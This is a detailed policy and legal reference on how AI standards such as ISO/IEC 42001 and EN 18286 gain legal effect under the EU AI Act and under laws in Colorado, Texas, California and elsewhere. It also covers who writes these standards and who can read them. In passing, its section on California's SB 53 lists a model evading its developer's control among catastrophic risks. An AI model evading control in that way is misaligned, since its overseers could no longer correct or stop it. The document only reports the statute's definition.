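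These obstacles concern content, so an international standard with suitable requirements could still qualify. Logging looks like the easiest candidate, since recording events raises fewer questions about values than deciding what risk is acceptable. SC 42 already has a final draft logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, but JTC 21 is also preparing its own, prEN 18229-1. Companies that sell worldwide may therefore have to work with two sets of documents even where the technical differences are small. The Commission maintains that it prefers international standards where they fit the Act.

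### Where the programme stands

In July 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité. Most of the published documents are not among those the Commission requested. The table shows the status of the main documents for each subject of the request in early December 2026, or in July where no later information is available.

| Subject | Document | Position |
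|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German comment period closed on 11 November; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period closed on 7 October |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft issued in Slovenia in July |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July |
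| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development in July |
| Datasets, including bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development in July |

Every document in the table is late against the August 2025 deadline. Accuracy and robustness seem to be in the weakest position, because Portail Qualité's list of major projects contains no general standard on either. For a company whose software reads CVs, SC 42's project on language processing, ISO/IEC 23282, is closer to what it needs. A standard for computer vision would not help it.

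JTC 21 also plans a technical report on how the standards fit together. It will contain no requirements or guidance and will not give a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

The request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the risk management standard is forecast to be published. Unless JTC 21 finishes early, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again. The Commission also needs time to assess the standard. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption, and with the same interval, the risk management standard would be cited in about July 2027. Providers of recruitment software would then have five months to use it before the rules apply to them.

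#### The decision to skip a vote

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC acted to speed up the work. On 30 September they postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, without the Formal Vote.

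The main objection to skipping the vote is that CEN-CENELEC left comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a first edition could give a presumption of conformity despite known faults. Yet the timetable that ETUC described a few weeks later includes strictly limited periods for resolving comments. If the drafters correct a text after the enquiry, national bodies never vote on the version that companies will follow.

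The small drafting group also puts trade unions and consumer organisations at a disadvantage. They have few experts to send, and a group of people who are already active favours organisations with the resources to be present all the time. CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a fair answer on access, but it is easier to influence a draft while writing it than by commenting on it later. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission in November 2026 to ensure more transparency in this work.

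The boards justified the measures as exceptional and temporary, and the urgency was real. They wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but by October only the one on quality management was. The shortcut has so far led to some loss of legitimacy and has not delivered the standards on time.

#### New dates for the high-risk rules

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the start of the high-risk rules and gave late standards as one of the main reasons. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the date changed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, it changed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

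According to a recital, the Commission should have standards, guidance or other support in place "in due time", but the rules will apply from the new dates even if it does not. Providers would then have to show compliance without a presumption of conformity, which is legally possible but more expensive, especially for small companies. Another postponement would spare them this cost, but the people the rules protect, such as job applicants, would have to wait longer for that protection.

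The regulation also clarifies the grace period for older systems. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model if the design stays essentially unchanged, although systems intended for public authorities still face the 2030 deadline. The CV-screening company therefore has an incentive to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. If it retrains its software every few weeks, it may be hard to tell when a change becomes significant.

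### One provider and four ISO/IEC documents

Suppose the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also follows ISO/IEC 23894 on risk, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment and ISO/IEC TS 8200 on controllability. The table shows how much these documents help it comply with each article, if it applies them properly.

| Article | What helps | Does it give a presumption? | What the company still has to prove |
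|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 23894 for the process; 42005 for harm to applicants | No | It has reduced risks to applicants through design as far as feasible, tested against limits set in advance, and can justify the remaining risk |
| 10 Data | 42001 controls on data quality and provenance | No, but Article 42 gives a narrow one for data that reflect the setting of use | The data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it has looked for and addressed bias |
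| 11 Technical documentation | 42001 records; 42005 report | No | One file contains everything in the Act's Annex IV |
| 12 Record-keeping | 42001 control on event logs | No | The software automatically logs the events needed to trace risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 Transparency | 42001 controls on user documentation | No | Employers get instructions with all the required information and can interpret the scores |
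| 14 Human oversight | TS 8200 for stopping the software and taking over control | No | Recruiters can understand, question and override the scores under realistic conditions |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 42001 control on verification and validation; TS 8200 for tests of control functions | No, but meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions can settle cybersecurity | Accuracy is appropriate and declared, and the software copes with errors and unusual CVs |
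| 17 Quality management | 42001 for policy, responsibilities, training and internal audits | No; EN 18286 does | It has a compliance strategy, monitoring after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents |

None of the four documents gives a presumption of conformity with any of the eight articles, so the company has to argue each point itself. The documents still save work because the company can use its existing records as evidence, and an authority would probably take a careful risk file seriously whatever standard it follows.

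The exception for data in Article 42 does not depend on a standard. The law presumes that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting in which customers will use it. If the company trained and tested its software on recent job applications to German retailers, it could rely on this presumption when selling to German retailers. To sell the same software to Spanish hospitals, it would need new data or another argument. The presumption does not cover the rest of Article 10, so the company would still have to address any biased hiring decisions in the German data.

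The Cyber Resilience Act may help with part of Article 15. The first European standard to support that law appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. This route covers only products within the law's scope, so the company should check whether its software qualifies, particularly if it sells access through a website rather than a program that customers install.

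For a company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the most useful next step is to keep most of its management system and add EN 18286, which covers the legal duties missing from ISO/IEC 42001. For Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, it can use the European drafts to structure its evidence now, then check for changes when the final texts appear. It should not advertise its 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the Act, because a customer who relied on that claim could reasonably feel misled.

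### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties under Articles 53 and 55. Among other things, they must document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act allows harmonised standards to give a presumption of conformity with these duties too, but the Commission had not requested any such standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

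For now, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice plays a similar role to a standard by turning general duties into specific steps. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Independent experts drafted the code in a process organised by the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools.

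The AI Act lets a provider rely on an adequate code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Unlike a harmonised standard, a code gives no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof stays with the provider. If the AI Office doubts that a provider has properly assessed a model's risks, the provider can point to the steps it took under the code, but the AI Office can find a breach without having to disprove a presumption first.

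Regulation 2026/1744 widened this difference. The 2024 text allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, giving it general validity throughout the EU. The new text removes this power, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to a recital, formal approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

Signing a code still has advantages. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, and it has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code. Companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

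A developer's signature on the code of practice gives little help to companies that build on its model. If the CV-screening software runs on a signatory's language model, the software company can use the developer's documentation in its own technical file. The company must still show that the finished software meets Articles 9 to 15, because the code covers the model and not how an employer uses the software's scores.

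## How laws outside the European Union use the standards

Few laws outside the EU give a standard as much weight as a citation in the Official Journal does. The strongest statutes make a standard compulsory. Weaker ones presume that a company following a standard took reasonable care, offer the company a defence after a violation, or require it to disclose how it uses standards. Without such a statute, a standard can serve only as evidence in court. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives an American employer that screens job applicants with AI more legal protection in some states than in others.

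### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was one of the clearest attempts to give ISO/IEC 42001 legal effect by name, but it never came into force. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the act by the AI company xAI, and three days later a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement, according to LawFuel. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

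The 2024 act required employers and other deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued an employer, the court would have presumed that the employer had used such care, provided it had complied with the act's section on deployers. That section required a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. It also required yearly impact assessments, yearly checks for discrimination, and notices to applicants. An employer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore have lost the presumption by failing to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Even an employer that met all the section's requirements could have lost the case if the attorney general proved that it had not used reasonable care.

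The act also gave a company that had violated it a defence if the company discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then cured it. The company also had to comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The risk management programme could follow either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, so an employer with only a 42001 certificate might have had a suitable programme but no defence.

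The company had to prove the defence. Both the presumption and the defence applied only in actions by the attorney general, so neither would have helped the employer against a rejected applicant who sued under anti-discrimination law.

#### The replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It mentions neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework and contains no defence based on a standard. It also drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation.

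Instead, the employer must notify applicants that it uses AI. If the AI materially influenced a rejection, the employer must describe the AI's role within 30 days of the rejection. Rejected applicants can ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. They must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This last condition is stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which only requires overseers to be aware of automation bias. It concerns what reviewers do, so records of how often they change a decision, and why, would be better evidence than a certificate.

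The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January. An interim draft appeared on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect, and asked for at least twelve months. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to comply, but its complaint about the timing is reasonable. The law reduces the problem until 2030 by giving companies 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general considers a cure possible, although the attorney general can withhold this period for knowing or repeated violations.

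In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects companies to keep using governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. They may well do so, but in Colorado following a standard now counts only as evidence. Even compliance with the new act is not a defence under any other law.

### A defence in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a defence similar to the one Colorado abandoned.

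| | Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| How the company discovers the violation | Feedback it encourages, adversarial testing or internal review | Feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or internal review |
| Framework | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, or an alternative | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework |
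| When the framework matters | Always | Only if an internal review found the violation |
| Degree of compliance | "In compliance" | "Substantially complies" |
| Cure | Part of the defence | Not part of the defence, but a cure within 60 days of notice prevents a lawsuit |

Texas law does not name ISO/IEC 42001. The standard probably qualifies as an internationally recognised risk management framework, since Colorado's legislature treated it as one, but a Texas court would have to decide. A company does not need a framework if its testers found the violation.

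Texas imposes penalties only for violations that a company has not cured, and the defence does not mention a cure. Read literally, the defence would protect a company that found a violation in an internal review and did not fix it. A court might well look for a narrower reading.

The defence will seldom matter in cases about hiring software. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group does not by itself prove intent. If an employer's software rejects disabled applicants because it marks down gaps in employment, and nobody intended this, the employer probably has not violated the chapter. The chapter also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they follow a standard. The attorney general therefore bears most of the burden of proof. To use the defence, the company has to prove how it discovered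 the violation and, if it did so through an internal review, that it substantially complied with a framework.

### NIST's framework and its crosswalks

NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST did not write it as a legal test. It lists 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", for example, an organisation should have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The 2024 Generative AI Profile adds suggested actions for risks such as false output that sounds confident.

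Compliance with the NIST framework is hard to prove because NIST does not certify companies and the framework is not a checklist. Neither state's law settles whether a company that achieves 60 of the 72 outcomes complies substantially, and the 12 it left out might be the ones that matter most for its system.

Both laws also refer to the most recent version of NIST's document, so NIST can change the legal test without a vote in either legislature. This keeps the test up to date but exposes it to federal politics. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which Colorado had chosen as a benchmark for preventing discrimination.

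NIST publishes crosswalks, which are tables that match outcomes in its framework with clauses on the same subject in other documents, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. A crosswalk helps a company reuse its records and spot topics it has missed. A match does not establish that the two entries are equally strict, or that the company has carried out either of them.

No control heading in ISO/IEC 42001 covers human oversight, so a crosswalk might match NIST's outcome on deactivation with a general control on operating AI systems. The match would be a sensible guide to where the records might be. But an employer that relied on its 42001 certificate to prove the outcome would still have to show who can switch off the software and that the switch works.

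In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Identity matters for control because an operator needs to know which agent acted, and on whose authority, before revoking its access. NIST is not a regulator, so the results will bind companies only if a law or contract refers to them. To rely on a new document on agents in Texas, a company would have to argue that it was part of a recognised risk management framework.

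### California's duty to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the act does not name any specific standard.

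The Governor of California (2025) summarised this duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards, but the statute requires less. A developer could probably satisfy the statute by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted little of it.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework commits the developer to the internal audits in ISO/IEC 42001 and the developer skips them, the attorney general has to prove only that it made the commitment and didn't do the audits. This gives the voluntary standard some legal force, but also gives developers a reason to write vague commitments.

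Critics doubt that anyone will notice when developers break their commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" instead of verified compliance. The law protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about a framework, which makes concealment riskier. But it only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, so a developer could comply by explaining that it uses few.

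Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The critics object to largely the same feature. Flexibility makes sense while there is no agreed standard for catastrophic risk, but two developers can both comply with the law while using very different safeguards.

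The same act has a stronger mechanism for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the document then complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the document's requirements. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law. Legislatures could use the same mechanism for an ISO/IEC standard if its requirements were specific enough to determine whether a developer had failed to meet them.

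### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, cover similar subjects to the ISO/IEC standards. Companies that provide high-impact AI, for example for hiring or loan decisions, must have a risk management plan, human oversight and documentation, and must explain results as far as technically feasible. The act does not name any ISO/IEC standard, but it lets the government promote AI standards and cooperate with international bodies, and it supports voluntary certification by private organisations.

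Public bodies in South Korea must give priority consideration to certified products when they use high-impact AI. Certification can therefore help a company win a contract, but does not create a presumption that the company has met its legal duties. A hiring software company that followed ISO/IEC 23894 would still have to show that its risk management plan addressed the risks of its own product.

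China adopts international standards as national ones but uses its own for binding rules. It adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as GB/T 45081, where the "T" marks a recommended standard that companies may ignore. The prefix "GB" alone marks a mandatory standard. GB 45438, a Chinese standard not adopted from ISO/IEC, took effect in September 2025 and specifies how services must label AI-generated content. To enforce it, an authority has to show only that a label is missing or wrong, not that the company was careless. This works for labels because an inspector can see them. A mandatory standard on adequate human oversight would be much harder to enforce this way.

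The United Kingdom mostly uses the standards in guidance. In 2023 the government set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, instead of passing a general AI statute. Its February 2024 guidance suggested ISO/IEC standards that regulators could point companies to. BSI publishes British editions of many of these standards, but that does not make them binding. A British employer accused of discriminatory hiring would have to defend the result under equality law, and a certificate would show at most that the employer had tried to prevent discrimination.

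### The pull of trade law

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective. The duty also covers standards that are about to be completed, which could include ISO/IEC 42105 now that it has reached the final draft stage.

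In the leading case, Peru challenged an EU rule that allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard also allowed others under names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its rule, because the two contradicted each other. It also held that the complaining country has to prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate.

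A country that challenged the EU's separate AI standards would have to show, for instance, that ISO/IEC 23894 could protect fundamental rights as effectively as Article 9 of the AI Act. The EU would have a good answer, because the ISO/IEC guidance lets each organisation choose its own objectives.

Under Article 2.5, the WTO presumes that a technical regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it accords with international standards and serves an objective that the agreement explicitly lists. The complaining country can rebut this presumption. The list includes safety, health, the environment, national security and the prevention of deceptive practices, but does not mention discrimination or fundamental rights. A rule on emergency stops for warehouse robots could therefore benefit from the presumption more easily than a rule on bias in hiring software, although a government may still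 pursue objectives outside the list.

The agreement has other limits. It covers goods, so it applies clearly to a robot but less clearly to software that customers use through a website, which may count as a service. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns organisations, so it may not be a relevant standard for a rule on product characteristics. The US government only has to take reasonable measures to ensure that state laws, such as those in Texas and California, comply with the agreement. Enforcement is also weak because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. Trade law gives governments a reason to start from ISO/IEC texts, but it does not require them to accept a text that would not achieve their aims.

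The presumption in Article 2.5 protects only governments, so a robot manufacturer that follows an international standard cannot use the presumption as a defence if an injured worker sues.

### Standards as evidence in negligence

A worker injured by a robot can sue for negligence in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The worker has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Standards matter mostly in deciding whether the defendant breached that duty. A manufacturer can use its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that it acted reasonably, and a worker can use a departure from the standard as evidence that it did not, but in general neither is conclusive.

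The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the defendants had followed industry custom. The court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt available precautions. The same reasoning applies to a written standard, particularly in AI, where a text from 2020 or 2022 can miss risks that are now well known in the field.

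The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test for breach as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

*cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose a manufacturer follows every relevant clause of ISO/IEC TS 8200, so a supervisor can stop its robot remotely. A second sensor would cost $2,000 per robot and reduce the chance of a serious injury over the robot's life from 0.5% to 0.1%. If such an injury causes an average loss of $900,000, the sensor prevents an expected loss of 0.004 × $900,000 = $3,600, more than its price. Leaving it out could be negligent even though TS 8200 does not require it. If the sensor reduced the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, it would prevent an expected loss of $1,800, less than its price, and leaving it out would be easier to defend. Juries rarely have such exact figures, but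 the calculation shows why following a standard cannot be conclusive evidence of reasonable care. TS 8200 does not take into account what a second sensor would cost on this robot or how many injuries it would prevent.

A standard is more useful as evidence when it relates closely to what allegedly went wrong in the accident. A test report showing that the stop command worked under a full load would help the manufacturer if the worker claimed that the robot could not stop. A 42001 certificate would help much less, and the records behind it could hurt the company's case if its risk assessment had listed a second sensor as necessary and management had rejected the sensor to save money.

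California has a similar rule in a statute on AI audits. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The act does not create liability solely for failing to meet such a standard. Senator Jerry McNerney, its author, describes the framework as voluntary. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent auditors. Companies may pay the auditors who assess them, but the payment may not depend on the result.

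Another Californian law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper (2025), they can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability. The manufacturer could not escape liability by arguing that the robot decided by itself to turn into the worker's path, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the turn. Its records under a risk management standard might support that argument by showing which hazards it had looked for.

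The worker also has to prove causation. If a collapsing shelf pushed the robot sideways and the robot hit the worker 0.3 seconds later, a second sensor might have made no difference. In that case, the manufacturer would win on causation even if it had ignored every standard.

Negligence law is less useful to a rejected job applicant, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The applicant would normally rely on anti-discrimination law. In the United States, an employer can be liable for some practices that exclude a protected group without justification, even if it did not intend to discriminate. To defend such a claim, even an employer that followed a careful process has to justify the selection criterion itself, for example by showing that gaps in employment predict poor performance.

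## Who writes the standards and who can read them

The more weight a law gives to a standard, the more it matters who wrote the standard and whether the people it affects can read it. Private associations write both the ISO/IEC and the European standards. They close their meetings to the public and sell most of the finished texts.

### Who sits on the committees

National standards bodies hold the votes in SC 42 and JTC 21 and appoint the experts who write the drafts. When JTC 21 considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025, 21 national bodies approved, five abstained and none objected, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

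In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. CEN and CENELEC never answered its requests for a list of participants, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned summary of the report. The group also considered the code of conduct for experts too secretive. The code forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use unminuted information from a meeting. It does not ban naming members altogether, but there is no public list of members and their employers.

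JTC 21 ran its own survey from March 2025. The European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' figure, but the two may differ mainly in how they classify self-employed consultants. The campaigners counted them with business, while the survey may have counted them as independents. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

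Neither figure measures influence. An expert whose employer pays for two days of committee work a week can write whole clauses, while a volunteer may manage only one meeting a month. A multinational can also place employees in several countries' mirror committees, but a national disability charity can usually join only one. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for SC 42.

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but the people whom an AI system scores or rejects have at least as much at stake, even though they never use the standards.

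### What it costs to take part

EU law requires the European standards bodies to help small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers take part in their work. Four organisations receive EU money to represent these groups. The organisations can join discussions and submit comments, but they cannot vote on standards. The table gives their roles as the Commission described them in February 2026. The grant figures are yearly averages for all standards work, of which AI is a small part.

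| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

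If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to cover every subject from machinery to AI, while JTC 21 alone has five working groups.

The time required is at least as great an obstacle. ETUC reported that the 2025 committee drafts on risk management and quality management attracted more than 1,300 and 1,100 comments respectively. Just reading them, at three minutes each, would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. SC 42 then scheduled a five-day meeting in Sydney for October, and JTC 21 scheduled a four-day meeting in Copenhagen for November. To make joining easier, SC 42 surveyed its members in 2025, after a proposal from Canada, on how they bring in new experts.

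Small organisations can still gain important positions. The working group led by Small Business Standards (SBS) wrote EN 18286, the first standard cited under the AI Act, but its convenor has to seek consensus rather than argue for small firms. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. An expert on discrimination can therefore contribute when the committee discusses bias, if their organisation can spare them for several years.

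### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private, so the complaint was against the Commission. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also called for a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

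The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, and the Commission answered in February 2026. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fit together. The Commission had also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17. This is good evidence that the Commission does not automatically approve what the committee delivers.

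The Commission's answers on transparency were weaker. It had told the campaigners that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. Yet several of its officials can log in to JTC 21's folders, where they can see which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. The Commission was therefore helping to oversee a law-making process without knowing, at least from official records, which companies took part.

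The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI. This is a good reason not to copy the ban, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a committee can include an employee of an AI company and publish that fact. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

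European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues remained. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. It still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The headline of the Ombudsman's announcement two days later mentioned only the transparency request, so a reader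 could easily think the Commission had lost. The Commission does not have to follow the Ombudsman's suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC would not have to act on encouragement from the Commission.

### Three court cases

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the earlier one, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had sued its supplier of crushed rock after the floors of a Dublin youth centre cracked because the rock beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such rock. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, although a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but following it has legal effects, and the Commission initiates and monitors its drafting.

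The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not determine whether the rock was good enough under the sales contract. An employer that buys poor recruitment software could likewise argue that its supplier's full compliance with EN 18286 does not determine whether the software is good enough under their contract.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because citizens must be able to find out what the law requires of products. It did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

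At a hearing in March 2026, Commission official Guillaume Roty summarised the case law as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible", according to the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups (EESC, 2026). The judgment is narrower than his summary, because it concerned documents that someone had requested from the Commission and did not order anyone to publish all harmonised standards online. The EU's rules on access to documents leave copyright intact, so a person who obtains a standard may read it but not necessarily republish it.

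ISO and IEC responded in late 2024 by suing the Commission in the General Court (Case T-631/24) over its decision to disclose harmonised standards based on their texts. They consider the disclosure a violation of their copyright. The case was pending in 2025. The Commission and the Ombudsman discussed public access at length in early 2026 without mentioning a ruling, which suggests the case was still undecided then.

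The table applies the case law to texts on AI. It follows the Commission's view that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it.

| Text | Part of EU law? | Must the Commission disclose it on request? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, adopted in Europe but not cited | No | Probably not, while copyright and commercial interests protect it |
| EN 18286, cited in October 2026 | Yes | Yes, under *Public.Resource.Org* |
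| A future cited standard that reproduces an ISO/IEC text | Yes | Yes for now, but the ISO and IEC case could change this |
| Drafts, agendas and minutes of JTC 21 | No | No, according to the Commission; the Court has not decided |

A company that uses ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894 to organise its compliance has to buy the standard, even though it may form much of the company's evidence. A trade union that wants to check the company's claims has to buy it too. At an assumed 150 Swiss francs each, the nine published documents in this reference's first table would cost 1,350 francs. That would be a negligible expense for a large company but a noticeable one for a small advice centre. Copyright would also prevent the centre from putting the relevant clauses on its website for its clients.

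If ISO and IEC win, the Commission might have to withhold cited standards that reproduce their texts, or get a licence before releasing them. If they lose, they could refuse to let CEN use their work in harmonised standards. Most of the AI Act's standards would be unaffected because JTC 21 wrote them itself. The projects it develops jointly under ISO's lead, such as the one on evaluating language processing, are at risk.

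The standards bodies have a reasonable argument for charging, because sales help pay for the committees. If every text were free, the bodies might raise the fees for taking part, which would give wealthy companies even more influence. Public funding would avoid this, at least for the few dozen standards that support a particular law.

Under the Commission's view on drafts, the public's right to read a standard is strongest after the committee has finished it, when comments can no longer change that edition. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, but it does not reveal who proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

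### The proposal for a new regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012. The proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it may use common specifications, and let organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI contribute.

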